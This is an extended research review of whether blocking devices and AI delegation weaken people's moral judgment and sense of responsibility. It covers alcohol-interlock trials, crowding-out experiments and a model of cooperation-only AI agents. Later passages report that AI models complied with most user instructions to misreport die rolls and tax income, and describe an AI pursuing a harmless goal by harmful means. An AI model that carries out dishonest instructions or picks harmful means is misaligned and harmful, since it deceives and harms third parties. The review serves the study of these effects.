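Psychologists have tests that cover parts of moral skill. In the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s, people read about a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. They rank a list of considerations, and score higher if they put general principles above self-interest and existing rules. This tests how people reason about a problem that someone else has identified. In 1985, Muriel Bebeau and colleagues published a test of whether dental students notice ethical issues themselves. The students listened to recorded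 conversations with patients and responded as the dentist, and graders checked whether they had picked up the issues. Neither test measures how someone will act when doing right is expensive or embarrassing.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would measure people's moral judgment before and after they lived with a machine that blocked harmful actions, and compare the results with those of people who got only advice or nothing. A school messaging system would be a practical place to try it. Researchers could randomly assign each class to one of three versions. The first would block cruel messages and tell the sender why, the second would ask a question before sending, such as how the reader might feel, and the third would be the existing system. Assigning whole classes would keep most friends in the same group.

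After a year, all the pupils would take tests of noticing and reasoning that had already proved reliable for their age group. Graders wouldn't know which pupils had had the filter. The school would then switch everything off, and the pupils would take the tests again some months later. Researchers would need this second round to tell whether any decline in skill lasts, a question the Polish and Norwegian studies leave open. They should also record how pupils treat one another, since someone can judge well on a test and still behave badly.

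The tests should also separate skill from effort. Researchers could promise half of each group a reward for careful answers. If pupils who had the filter did worse without a reward but caught up when promised one, they would have kept the skill but lost some of their motivation to use it.

The experiment would have to be large. If the true effect were 0.20 of a standard deviation, as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, researchers would need about 390 pupils per group by the standard formula, or nearly 1,200 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Assigning whole classes would raise the number further, because classmates tend to resemble one another.

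No ethics committee would let researchers leave people free to commit grave harms to see whether they learn from it. Researchers could only test minor wrongs, such as unkind messages, but those are also the cases where blocking people is most likely to deprive them of useful practice.

It would be simpler to test how an alcohol lock affects the judgment it replaces. Researchers could randomly assign locks to some of several hundred volunteers, then after a year ask everyone to drink in a laboratory and guess their alcohol level. If drivers with locks guessed worse than the others, they had probably let the device judge for them, whereas if they guessed better, they had learned from its readings.

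## How do people behave once the block is gone?

Nobody has yet directly tested what blocking does to moral skill. The closest thing to a test is the American programmes that have fitted alcohol locks to cars, and later removed them, since the late 1980s, because police records show what drivers do once nothing stops the car from starting. After the lock comes off, these drivers should drive drunk more often than similar drivers who never had one if it weakened their judgment or their concern for others, less often if they learned better habits, and about as often if neither happened.

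### The first Maryland trial

Drivers who accept a lock may differ from drivers who refuse one, so randomised trials are the best evidence. In *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (1999), Beck, Rauch and colleagues report a trial of 1,387 Maryland drivers who wanted their licences back. They averaged more than three alcohol offences each. For a year, half could drive only cars with an ignition interlock. The others got the usual conditions, which banned them from driving after any drinking and typically required them to report to a probation monitor.

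During that year, 17 of the 698 drivers in the interlock programme committed another alcohol offence, compared with 46 of the 689 others, a 64 percent lower risk (relative risk 0.36). The count includes everyone assigned to the programme, even the 14 percent who never complied and the 23 percent who had no lock fitted but promised not to drive a car without one. Ten of the 17 offenders had installed a lock, so they presumably drove another car or found a way around the device.

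Most drivers had the lock removed after the year ended. In the second year, 24 of the remaining 681 drivers from the interlock programme offended (3.5 percent), compared with 17 of the remaining 643 drivers in the comparison group (2.6 percent). The relative risk was 1.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.72 to 2.46, so the result is consistent with anything from a modest benefit to a large harm.

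The second-year comparison is also slightly biased against the interlock group. It leaves out everyone who had offended in the first year, which removed 46 people from the ordinary group but only 17 from the interlock group. The ordinary group therefore lost more of its worst drivers, so the interlock group should have offended slightly more in the second year even if the lock had changed nobody. Over both years, 5.9 percent of the interlock group offended, against 9.1 percent of the ordinary group.

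Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, a 2004 review of this trial and ten non-randomised ones, found no evidence that the benefit lasts after the interlock is removed. Most of the studies were not of high quality, according to the review.

### What happened elsewhere

The Community Guide's *Ignition Interlocks Recommended to Prevent Impaired Driving Re-Arrests* summarises, for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a larger review of 15 studies. While the locks were installed, re-arrests for drunk driving were a median of 67 percent lower than in comparison groups. The full review, *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011), also lists what happened in each place after the locks were removed.

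The table below gives those results and two from the original papers. One is a second Maryland trial by Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2010), *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers with multiple alcohol offenses*. The other is a study of repeat offenders in New Mexico by Roth, Voas and Marques (2007), *Mandating Interlocks for Fully Revoked Offenders*. A figure of 1 means drivers with locks reoffended at the same rate as the comparison group, and a figure below 1 means they reoffended less.

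| Programme | Offenders | With the lock | After removal (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Repeat | 0.19 | 0.52 (0.41–0.65) |
| Colorado | Repeat | 0.16 | 0.58 (not significant) |
| West Virginia | First-time | 0.23 | 0.70 (0.32–1.53) |
| Maryland, second trial | Repeat | 0.64 | 0.74 (0.56–0.98) |
| New Mexico | First-time | 0.39 | 0.82 (not significant) |
| Alberta | First-time | 0.05 | 0.91 (0.59–1.39) |
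| Oregon | Repeat | 0.60 | 0.94 (0.73–1.20) |
| Alberta | Repeat | 0.11 | 0.96 (0.69–1.32) |
| New Mexico | Repeat | 0.34 | 0.96 (0.76–1.21) |
| North Carolina | Repeat | 0.38 | 1.07 (0.53–2.18) |
| Maryland, first trial | Repeat | 0.36 | 1.33 (0.72–2.46) |
| Quebec | First-time | 0.20 | 1.37 (1.21–1.56) |
| Quebec | Repeat | 0.34 | 1.93 (1.02–3.66) |
| West Virginia | Repeat | 0.25 | 2.06 (1.63–2.60) |

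In nine of the 14 rows, the drivers did not differ significantly from the comparison group once the lock was gone. One would expect this if the lock had stopped them from driving drunk but had not otherwise changed them.

Repeat offenders in Quebec and West Virginia did worse after the lock came off, as critics of blocking would predict. But these were not randomised trials, and drivers with locks may have been on the road more. States usually offer the lock in exchange for a shorter licence suspension, and many suspended drivers put off getting their licences back for a year or more. In Quebec, first-time offenders had 3.56 times as many crashes of all kinds as the comparison group while the lock was on, but about the same rate of single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol. This suggests a lot of extra sober driving. If drivers kept driving more after the lock came off,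 they had more chances to drive drunk and get caught.

West Virginia's result is harder to dismiss because its program accepted only drivers who had enrolled in treatment and had not recently driven on a suspended licence. These drivers should have been safer than average, yet they reoffended twice as often. Either more driving or a harmful effect of the lock could explain this.

The Illinois study had the best result, but it compared drivers in the programme with people who had received restricted permits before it began. Changes in policing or in attitudes to drunk driving between the two periods could partly explain the low figure.

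### The second Maryland trial

The second Maryland trial is a better test than the first. It was larger (1,927 drivers) and longer (two years of restrictions, then two years of follow-up). It also kept drivers who offended in the first two years in the later comparison, so the ordinary group didn't look better just because its worst drivers had been excluded.

Drivers in the interlock programme had a 36 percent lower risk of reoffending during the restrictions and a 26 percent lower risk in the two years afterwards. Rauch and colleagues describe their study as the first to find significantly lower reoffending than in a control group after an interlock programme had ended.

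They suggest that drivers had unlearned drunk driving. Drivers who get home drunk a hundred times without being arrested learn that they can get away with it. With the lock, they learn the opposite because the car never starts when they are drunk, and they may learn this better over two years than over one.

However, the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.038), and the first trial's result was in the opposite direction. The later trial also tested a whole programme rather than the device alone. Only 56 percent of the interlock group had a lock for the full period, and their licences carried the restriction in bold red letters, which may have deterred some drivers from drink-driving. Both groups had already completed their licence suspensions and any required treatment.

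The second trial is still good evidence against the claim that locks make repeat offenders more dangerous later. The two trials' confidence intervals overlap, and both include a small lasting benefit.

### Learning to live with the lock

Drivers learn something while they have a lock. In *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* (2016), Voas, Tippetts and colleagues cite Vanlaar and colleagues' study of 7,433 offenders. In their first three months, 54 percent failed at least one breath test badly enough that the car wouldn't start, compared with 22 percent in the last three months of a two-year term.

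Other research they cite found that drivers managed this without cutting back much on either drinking or driving. They had learned to separate the two, perhaps by leaving the car at home or waiting until morning. Drivers had to plan in order to get home, though critics might have expected a lock to make such planning unnecessary. Yet their reoffending returned to its earlier level once the locks were removed. By Ferdman's distinction, most of them had acquired a habit that depended on the lock, not a skill they could use without it.

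Interviews with 153 convicted drivers in upstate New York found a similar pattern. According to Newswise, their driving after drinking fell by 82 percent between the arrest and the installation of the lock, then by a further 58 percent with the lock. After removal, it rose to about the level before installation but stayed below the level before the arrest. Any lasting improvement therefore seems to have come mostly from the arrest and its consequences. The study relied on the drivers' own reports, but these measure drunk driving more directly than arrest records do. Beck and colleagues note that researchers have estimated that a person drives drunk at least 200 times for each arrest.

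### Adding treatment

If drivers change their behaviour only because of the lock, a state could use the time while it is installed to address their drinking. Since 2008, Florida has required drivers to enter treatment for alcohol problems after three violations, each defined as two failed breath tests within four hours. Treatment generally lasts 8 to 12 weeks, and the lock stays on until a therapist certifies that the driver has finished.

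Voas and colleagues compared 640 repeat offenders whom the state had ordered into treatment with 806 similar offenders who had only one or two violations and so were not. After the lock came off, the treated group reoffended 32 percent less (95 percent interval 9 to 49). The researchers estimate that treatment prevented 41 arrests and 13 crashes. Both groups had locks, so the difference is evidence for treatment, while the lock helped by identifying who needed it. The study wasn't randomised, but the comparison group had a slightly better record on the device, so one would have expected the treated group to do worse.

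Sweden's results are often cited as another exception. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, says in *How effective is an alcohol interlock in preventing risky road user behaviour?* that Swedish programmes can produce more lasting change if they also tackle the cause of the drinking and continue medical check-ups after the interlock is removed. In the study that Elder and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had finished such a programme had an arrest rate of 1.8 percent a year, against 4.0 percent in a comparison group. But those rates were based on only three and nine arrests. Only 11 percent of eligible drivers had volunteered, and the results left out people expelled from the programme for not following their treatment plan.

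Another approach, used in some American states, is to keep the lock on until the driver has gone a period without violations. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving repeat offenses* reports reoffending rates of 1.7 and 3.7 percent in two states with such laws (Tennessee and Washington) and 5.6 and 6 percent in two without them (Arkansas and Iowa). With only four states compared, differences in policing or record-keeping could easily account for the gap.

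A lock's records can also be used to advise drivers. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* describes a pilot programme in Texas in which counsellors showed drivers their monthly breath-test records and helped them work out how to avoid the next failure. The counselling prompted drivers to think about what they had done, as defenders of advising recommend, while the lock protected everyone else.

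### Convicted drivers and everyone else

All these people had been caught driving drunk, most of them several times, and many were probably dependent on alcohol. They had less good judgment about drinking and driving to lose than the woman from the dinner. If she has always planned her trips home out of concern for cyclists, a lock could weaken that concern. Studies of repeat offenders wouldn't detect this, because many of them never had that concern.

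These studies provide even less evidence about her son, because the drivers in them all learned to drive in ordinary cars. The programmes generally required a lock for between five months and three years. No study has followed people who grew up with locks in every car and then drove a car without one.

Trials of speed limiters involved more typical drivers. In British trials run by the University of Leeds in the 2000s, drivers spent a month with the limiter off, four months with it on, though they could override it, and a final month with it off again. Speeding fell while the limiter was on and largely came back in the final month. This suggests that ordinary drivers, too, may go back to driving as they did before, though four months is a short time to lose a skill or form a habit.

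### When control weakens a motive

In some experiments outside traffic, people behaved worse after a control was removed than before it was introduced. These experiments are the main evidence for crowding out.

The best-known experiment took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini recorded late arrivals for four weeks, and then six of the centres began to fine parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness rose and settled at about twice its earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine in week 17, lateness stayed high for the remaining four weeks.

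Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. A late parent had been imposing on a teacher, but the fine let her buy extra childcare, which became free when the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents learned from the small fine that the centre would not punish them more severely.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a control closer to a block in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some of them to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal could set a minimum or leave the amount up to the agent. Agents gave about 17.5 points on average when the principal set a minimum of 10, compared with 23 when the principal set none. Many took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave little more than they had to.

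But a minimum of 20 points was strict enough to raise the average amount agents gave, because the extra points it forced selfish agents to give outnumbered the points resentful agents held back. Agents also gave considerably more when the experimenters imposed the minimum than when the principal chose it, apparently because they minded the distrust more than the restriction.

*Undermining Trust and Cooperation* (2006), by Laetitia Mulder and colleagues, studied what happens after a control ends, which Falk and Kosfeld did not. Group members decided how much to contribute to a common fund, and some groups began with a penalty for contributing too little. After the researchers removed the penalty, people in those groups trusted the other members less, and cooperated less, than people who had never had a penalty. They had apparently come to think that the others had contributed only to avoid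 it.

### When cooperation carries over

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had people play repeated games in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. For some, each game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after every round, so cooperation was the better strategy because a player who cheated would probably face retaliation. For others, the chance was only one in eight, which made cheating more profitable.

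Everyone then played one-off games with strangers, where nobody could retaliate. People who had got used to cooperating were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness than people who had got used to cheating. The effect appeared mainly among people who tended to rely on intuition instead of careful calculation, as one would expect if it came from habit.

The main comparison was between people trained in long games and people trained in short ones, so the gap may be partly due to people learning to be selfish in the short games. The long games also encouraged cooperation without forcing it, so players could cheat in any round and see what happened.

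A later experiment tested something closer to enforcement by an authority. In *From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens* (2017), Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and David Rand had some groups play under a central system that punished people who contributed too little. These people were later more generous to strangers than people who had played without it, though no more willing to punish selfishness. So outside enforcement can strengthen good motives rather than crowd them out.

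### What might separate the cases

One difference between the fine and an alcohol lock is that the fine put a price on the bad act. Parents could pay to be late, but a driver with a lock can't tell herself that she has paid for the right to drive drunk. She might still treat the lamp as permission to drink. If she used to drink nothing before driving and now drinks until the lamp turns yellow, she is behaving rather like the agents who gave only the minimum.

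The reason for the control also matters. Unlike a lock in a convicted driver's car, one fitted to every new car is no more a judgment of the driver than a seat belt is. If the resentment in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment came from feeling distrusted, people should resent universal locks less. A wife might strongly resent a lock if her husband insisted on it for her car but not for his own.

Mulder's result depends instead on people's tendency to cooperate only if they expect others to do the same. Someone who thinks the rest of the group is selfish has less reason to contribute. Driving sober is different, because cyclists are just as vulnerable whether or not other drivers are careful. A filter on a school messaging system is more worrying. If a pupil concludes that her classmates are polite only because of the filter, she may expect insults when the school turns it off, and send the first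 one herself.

The habit experiments gave people many chances to choose cooperation and find that it went well. A driver whose car won't start doesn't choose to stay off the road, but she does choose what to do next. She may take a taxi again if she did so last time and had a pleasant evening, but if she spent an hour waiting in the rain, she may just look forward to getting rid of the lock. Counselling and treatment seem to help, perhaps partly because they can make the alternatives to drunk driving easier to live with.

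These explanations fit the results, but they come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. None of the researchers varied all these features in a single study. The laboratory games also lasted only minutes or hours and involved small sums of money, so they offer only hints about how people would behave after years of living with a machine.

### An AI that permits only cooperation

A block could also make decent people more or less common without changing any individual. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu describe how this could happen, using the model of selfish people and conditional cooperators introduced earlier.

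Imagine two traders whose AI agents exchange goods on their behalf. Each trader can cooperate by sending sound goods or defect by sending faulty ones. The model gives the following material payoffs to the first trader, and the second trader's are the mirror image:

| | Second trader cooperates | Second trader defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trader cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| First trader defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

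Selfish traders care only about these payoffs, so they always do better by defecting. Conditional cooperators also get a bonus in personal satisfaction, b = 3, when both sides cooperate. For them, mutual cooperation is worth 6, more than the 5 they could get by cheating a cooperative partner. But they would still rather defect than let someone exploit them.

A conditional cooperator therefore has to guess what the other trader will do. She cooperates if she thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is at least

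κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S) = 1 / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1) = 0.5.

Nobody can tell who is a conditional cooperator. If fewer than half of traders are conditional cooperators, even they defect, and everyone earns 1.

Now each trader can choose between two AIs, and the other trader can see which one they chose. The moral AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI lets its user cooperate or cheat. The moral AI solves the problem of trust for conditional cooperators, who know they can safely cooperate with anyone using it, but selfish traders know they can safely cheat them.

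Suppose nobody uses the moral AI yet and a conditional cooperator considers it. If she meets another conditional cooperator, it turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, and she gains 6 − 1 = 5. If she meets a selfish trader, it leaves her with 0 instead of 1. So it is worth adopting only if the share of conditional cooperators is above

(P − S) / (R + b − S) = 1 / 6,

or about 17 percent. Between one sixth and one half, the moral AI makes cooperation possible where there would otherwise be none.

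But selfish traders gain more from it. The table works out the average material payoffs from the model's formulas.

| Conditional cooperators among all traders | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish traders' payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 40 percent, both types earn more than the 1 they would get without any AI. But the model assumes that types with higher material payoffs become more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. As it falls, they have less reason to use the moral AI. When their share reaches one sixth, nobody uses the AI and everyone defects again. Without the AI, their share would have stayed at 40 percent, because both types would have earned the same.

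Ao and Wu then relax three assumptions:

- **Traders may not see each other's AI.** If each sees the other's only half the time, the moral AI is less useful, and traders abandon it sooner. With the payoffs above, the share of conditional cooperators stops falling at one third instead of one sixth.
- **The moral AI may fail.** Suppose it leaves its user free to cheat one time in ten. Others still trust it, and its users occasionally get to exploit someone, so it stays attractive for longer. The share of conditional cooperators then falls slightly further, to about 15.5 percent.
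- **Traders may refuse a deal.** If everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to trade with anyone who doesn't, selfish people have to use it too. Everyone earns 3, and the share of conditional cooperators no longer falls. But the model also allows other outcomes in which selfish traders still come out ahead.

The third result suggests that the trouble comes from binding only some people. If a law required everyone to use the moral AI, selfish traders would have no one to exploit, and both types would again earn 3. The problem also doesn't arise with alcohol locks, since a driver without a lock gains nothing by meeting a driver with one. The model fits AI agents that bargain or trade for their users much better than it fits cars.

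Ao and Wu's model is also theoretical, and they chose its payoffs for illustration. Its most important assumption is that material success makes a type more common. That might happen if people copied whoever was doing well, or if honest firms went out of business, but the model has no specified timescale.

Ao and Wu describe a decline that occurs through selection across a population, not through change within individuals. An experiment that gave people the moral AI and tested their character a year later might therefore find no change in anyone, even if the selection had already begun.

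## Do people feel, and bear, less responsibility?

A driver with an alcohol lock may keep her judgment and her concern for cyclists, yet come to feel that keeping drunk people off the road is the lock's job. Experiments can test whether machines make people feel this way, but whether she would be right depends on what she controlled and knew.

Researchers have described several ways a machine might weaken someone's sense of responsibility. People may stop checking a machine they trust, feel distant from the people they affect, or get a machine to do something wrong without explicitly telling it to.

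### Trusting the machine to notice

Automation complacency occurs when people check an automated system less because they trust it. A driver whose alcohol lock has been right for years may stop counting her drinks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. The driver shows this bias if she feels unsteady but drives off because the lock's lamp turns green.

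Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and explained them in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and checking the machine competes with work they must do by hand. On this account, a complacent person may feel as responsible as ever but be busy with another task.

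Automation bias can be very strong. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people watched gauges while doing a tracking task. An automated aid sometimes gave them wrong instructions. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed such instructions, even though they could have checked other information that contradicted the aid.

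In a later flight simulator experiment, Skitka's group told some people they would have to justify their strategies and results. These people missed fewer problems, followed fewer wrong instructions and did better overall. So people who expect to answer for a result seem to check the machine more carefully. The experiment doesn't show that relying on a machine makes people feel less answerable.

### The moral buffer

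Mary Cummings, an engineer, thinks computer interfaces can have that effect too. She uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance that an interface puts between a person and the harm they do. Her main example is a missile that soldiers can fire from over 1,000 miles away. She distinguishes the buffer from what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, in which people silence their conscience to do something wrong. The buffer is a feature of the equipment or procedure, and it makes disengagement easier.

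Part of Cummings's evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person fake electric shocks that they believed were real. By her account, 70 percent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 percent did when the victim was out of sight and out of contact. This supports the claim about distance, though the participants weren't using computers. Cummings also notes that people tend to take less responsibility in groups, and suggests that they may treat a computer as another member of the group. In 2006 she thought researchers understood this poorly, and her paper doesn't test it.

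The idea fits the people who run a block much better than it fits a drunk driver, because a lock doesn't put the driver any further from the cyclist. An engineer who sets the threshold for a message filter sees how many messages it deletes, but may never hear from a man whose appeal for help was one of them. When a bank clerk can't release a customer's money, he can tell her that the system doesn't allow it, and may stop asking whether it should.

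### The drone experiment

Faas and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether blocking actions changes felt responsibility, asking people to supervise a delivery drone. They analysed results from 274 participants, each of whom watched ten 40-second flight videos. In every flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. The video stopped ten seconds later, and the participant then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with all six and others with four, two or one.

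In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would be judging a failure. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Drone supervisors with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and that they understood it less. Ratings of responsibility didn't differ significantly among the other three groups. Limiting people to one action was also the only restriction that significantly improved their decisions. They made better and faster decisions in the first nine flights, but cutting the options from six to four or two brought no significant improvement.

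Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against leaving people a choice in name only. Participants with one action could still reject it, for example, but that would not have saved the drone. Across the experiment, people rejected all the actions offered in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small drop in felt responsibility between six options and two.

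The paper contradicts itself on whether people shifted blame to the AI. The abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change with the number of options, but the results section reports a significant difference overall (p < 0.01) and between people with one option and people with six. Both report that ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change.

The experiment has other limits. Nobody could get hurt, the participants probably knew little about drones, and felt responsibility was measured only by their answers to a single statement. The AI had also been right nine times in a row before the crash, so the results may not apply to a system that people have already seen fail.

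The AI blocked mistakes instead of wrongdoing, which matters even more for the debate about harm prevention. None of the participants had a reason to want the drone to crash, so the study can't show how someone feels when a lock stops them from driving drunk. A driver whose car won't start can also call a taxi, ask a friend for a ride or walk, so she is more like the participants with several options, who felt about as responsible as those with all six.

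### Getting a machine to cheat

People can also use a machine to do wrong while keeping some distance from the act. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a common test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

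| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Typed in each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Said what number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or very dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

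In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish not to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, without having to spell out the lie as they would when writing a rule that turns every 1 into a 6. In an interview in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat*, Zoe Rahwan said people seem to have a moral compass, but delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore.

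This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell among people who had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. The goal dial also set a strict standard, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. Anyone who avoided the ends of the scale out of caution was therefore counted as a partial cheat. The main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, but a cautious middle setting would have raised those numbers too.

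The studies also don't show that delegating made people feel less responsible. They measured cheating, which may have become easier for other reasons. When Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions, they found no clear pattern.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language to either a person or an AI model. In the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask for significantly more from machines than from people. In a tax game where 35 percent of declared income went to the Red Cross, they told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told human agents to declare (82.9 percent versus 85.0 percent).

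The bigger difference was in how often human and AI agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by doing so. The four AI models carried out about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax game. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

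When a human agent refuses to cheat, the person who gave the order has to decide again whether to do so. A machine that refuses could have the same effect. In the study, the models cheated less when warnings were added, and the most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. The study didn't test how users would respond to a refusal, but having to decide again might strengthen their sense of responsibility.

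Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it improved behavior in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. AI can also influence people's honesty when they make the decision themselves. In another die-roll experiment, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people who read AI-written advice encouraging dishonesty reported an average roll of 4.99, compared with 4.22 for people who read no advice. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. Advice encouraging honesty made no difference, which weakens the hope that an AI adviser could replace a block.

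### Handing over a moral choice

A separate study of delegation did measure felt responsibility. In two experiments, Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 5,639 people to choose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others to another participant. For most of them, the researchers actually paid out one in ten of the donations.

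In the larger experiment, 27.8 percent of people delegated when the delegate was an AI, compared with 18.3 percent when it was a person. Those who delegated rated their own responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and the gap was 0.24 points wider with an AI. But people chose whether to delegate, so those who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into trusting the AI so that they can hand over an uncomfortable choice. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities only slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and only 19 percent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Some may have been fooling themselves, but it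 isn't absurd to think software might be better at comparing two charities.

### Sharing blame with an AI

Other experiments suggest that working with an AI can make people take more of the blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine processing bank loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. Participants then read that an audit had found their team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants. They weren't told which team member had made the mistake.

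On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave themselves 7 to 10 points more responsibility if their partner was an AI. When they judged someone else's team, they gave the human 9 to 14 points more. One study suggests this is because participants saw the AI as less free to make its own decisions.

These results are about imaginary mistakes, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies. The scales also mostly measured how people divided responsibility between two teammates. A higher score therefore means someone took a larger share, but they may still have felt less responsible than if they had worked alone.

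People blame the AI more when it clearly made the harmful choice. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who gave an AI a harmless goal. The AI chose harmful means, and people lost money. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. They also rated the AI as better able to have foreseen the result (67.9, versus 38.1 for the user).

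People may assign responsibility to whoever seems to have had a real choice, which would explain all these findings. In the bank stories, they assume the human had a choice, while in the story about the harmless goal, the AI plainly had one. The drone supervisors with one option had almost no choice and felt less responsible. To test this explanation, researchers would need to vary the amount of choice within a single task.

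### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

People's feelings about blame can be wrong, so philosophers also ask who is in fact responsible. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator usually can.
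3. A machine that learns changes its behaviour through experience, in ways that neither of them can fully predict or control.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The last step is the weakest. A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, but may still be to blame for letting a dangerous dog off the lead. Similarly, a company that can't predict a particular error can often predict that its system will make errors of that kind, and it decides whether to sell the system anyway. A gap in responsibility remains only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred.

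Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that design choices create "ethics sinks" in government offices, meaning arrangements in which responsibility is lost. An office can decide which person answers for each decision and make sure that staff can check whether the AI works properly. If it does neither, officials can't blame the technology when nobody is answerable.

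In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with machines, describes a different danger. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish compares such operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

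Cummings describes a case where operators could easily have been blamed for an automated system's mistake. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training for such a complex system. Calling the deaths operator error would have ignored the people who designed the system and gave the operators so little chance to stop it.

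In a responsibility gap, nobody can fairly take the blame. This can lead to a moral crumple zone, where the wrong person takes it, because people who are angry about a death and can't find anyone responsible may blame whoever was closest to the machine.

### When the machine blocks the right act

Suppose the woman from the dinner has drunk nothing, and her father has a heart attack at a remote farmhouse. No ambulance can reach them in time. Her alcohol lock misreads her breath, the car won't start, and he dies. She isn't to blame, because she tried to save him and the lock stopped her.

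This might change if the car had an emergency bypass and she didn't use it. If she knew about the bypass and forgot it in her panic, most people would excuse her. If nobody had ever shown it to her, an official report that blamed her for not using it would make her a moral crumple zone.

There is no responsibility gap here either. A breath sensor that doesn't learn makes errors that its manufacturer can measure. The manufacturer has to answer for the error rate, the garage for maintenance, and the lawmakers for deciding whether locks need a bypass. They may have to answer without being to blame. Lawmakers who knew that locks would save many lives and very occasionally cause a death may have made the right decision, but they still owe the daughter an explanation.

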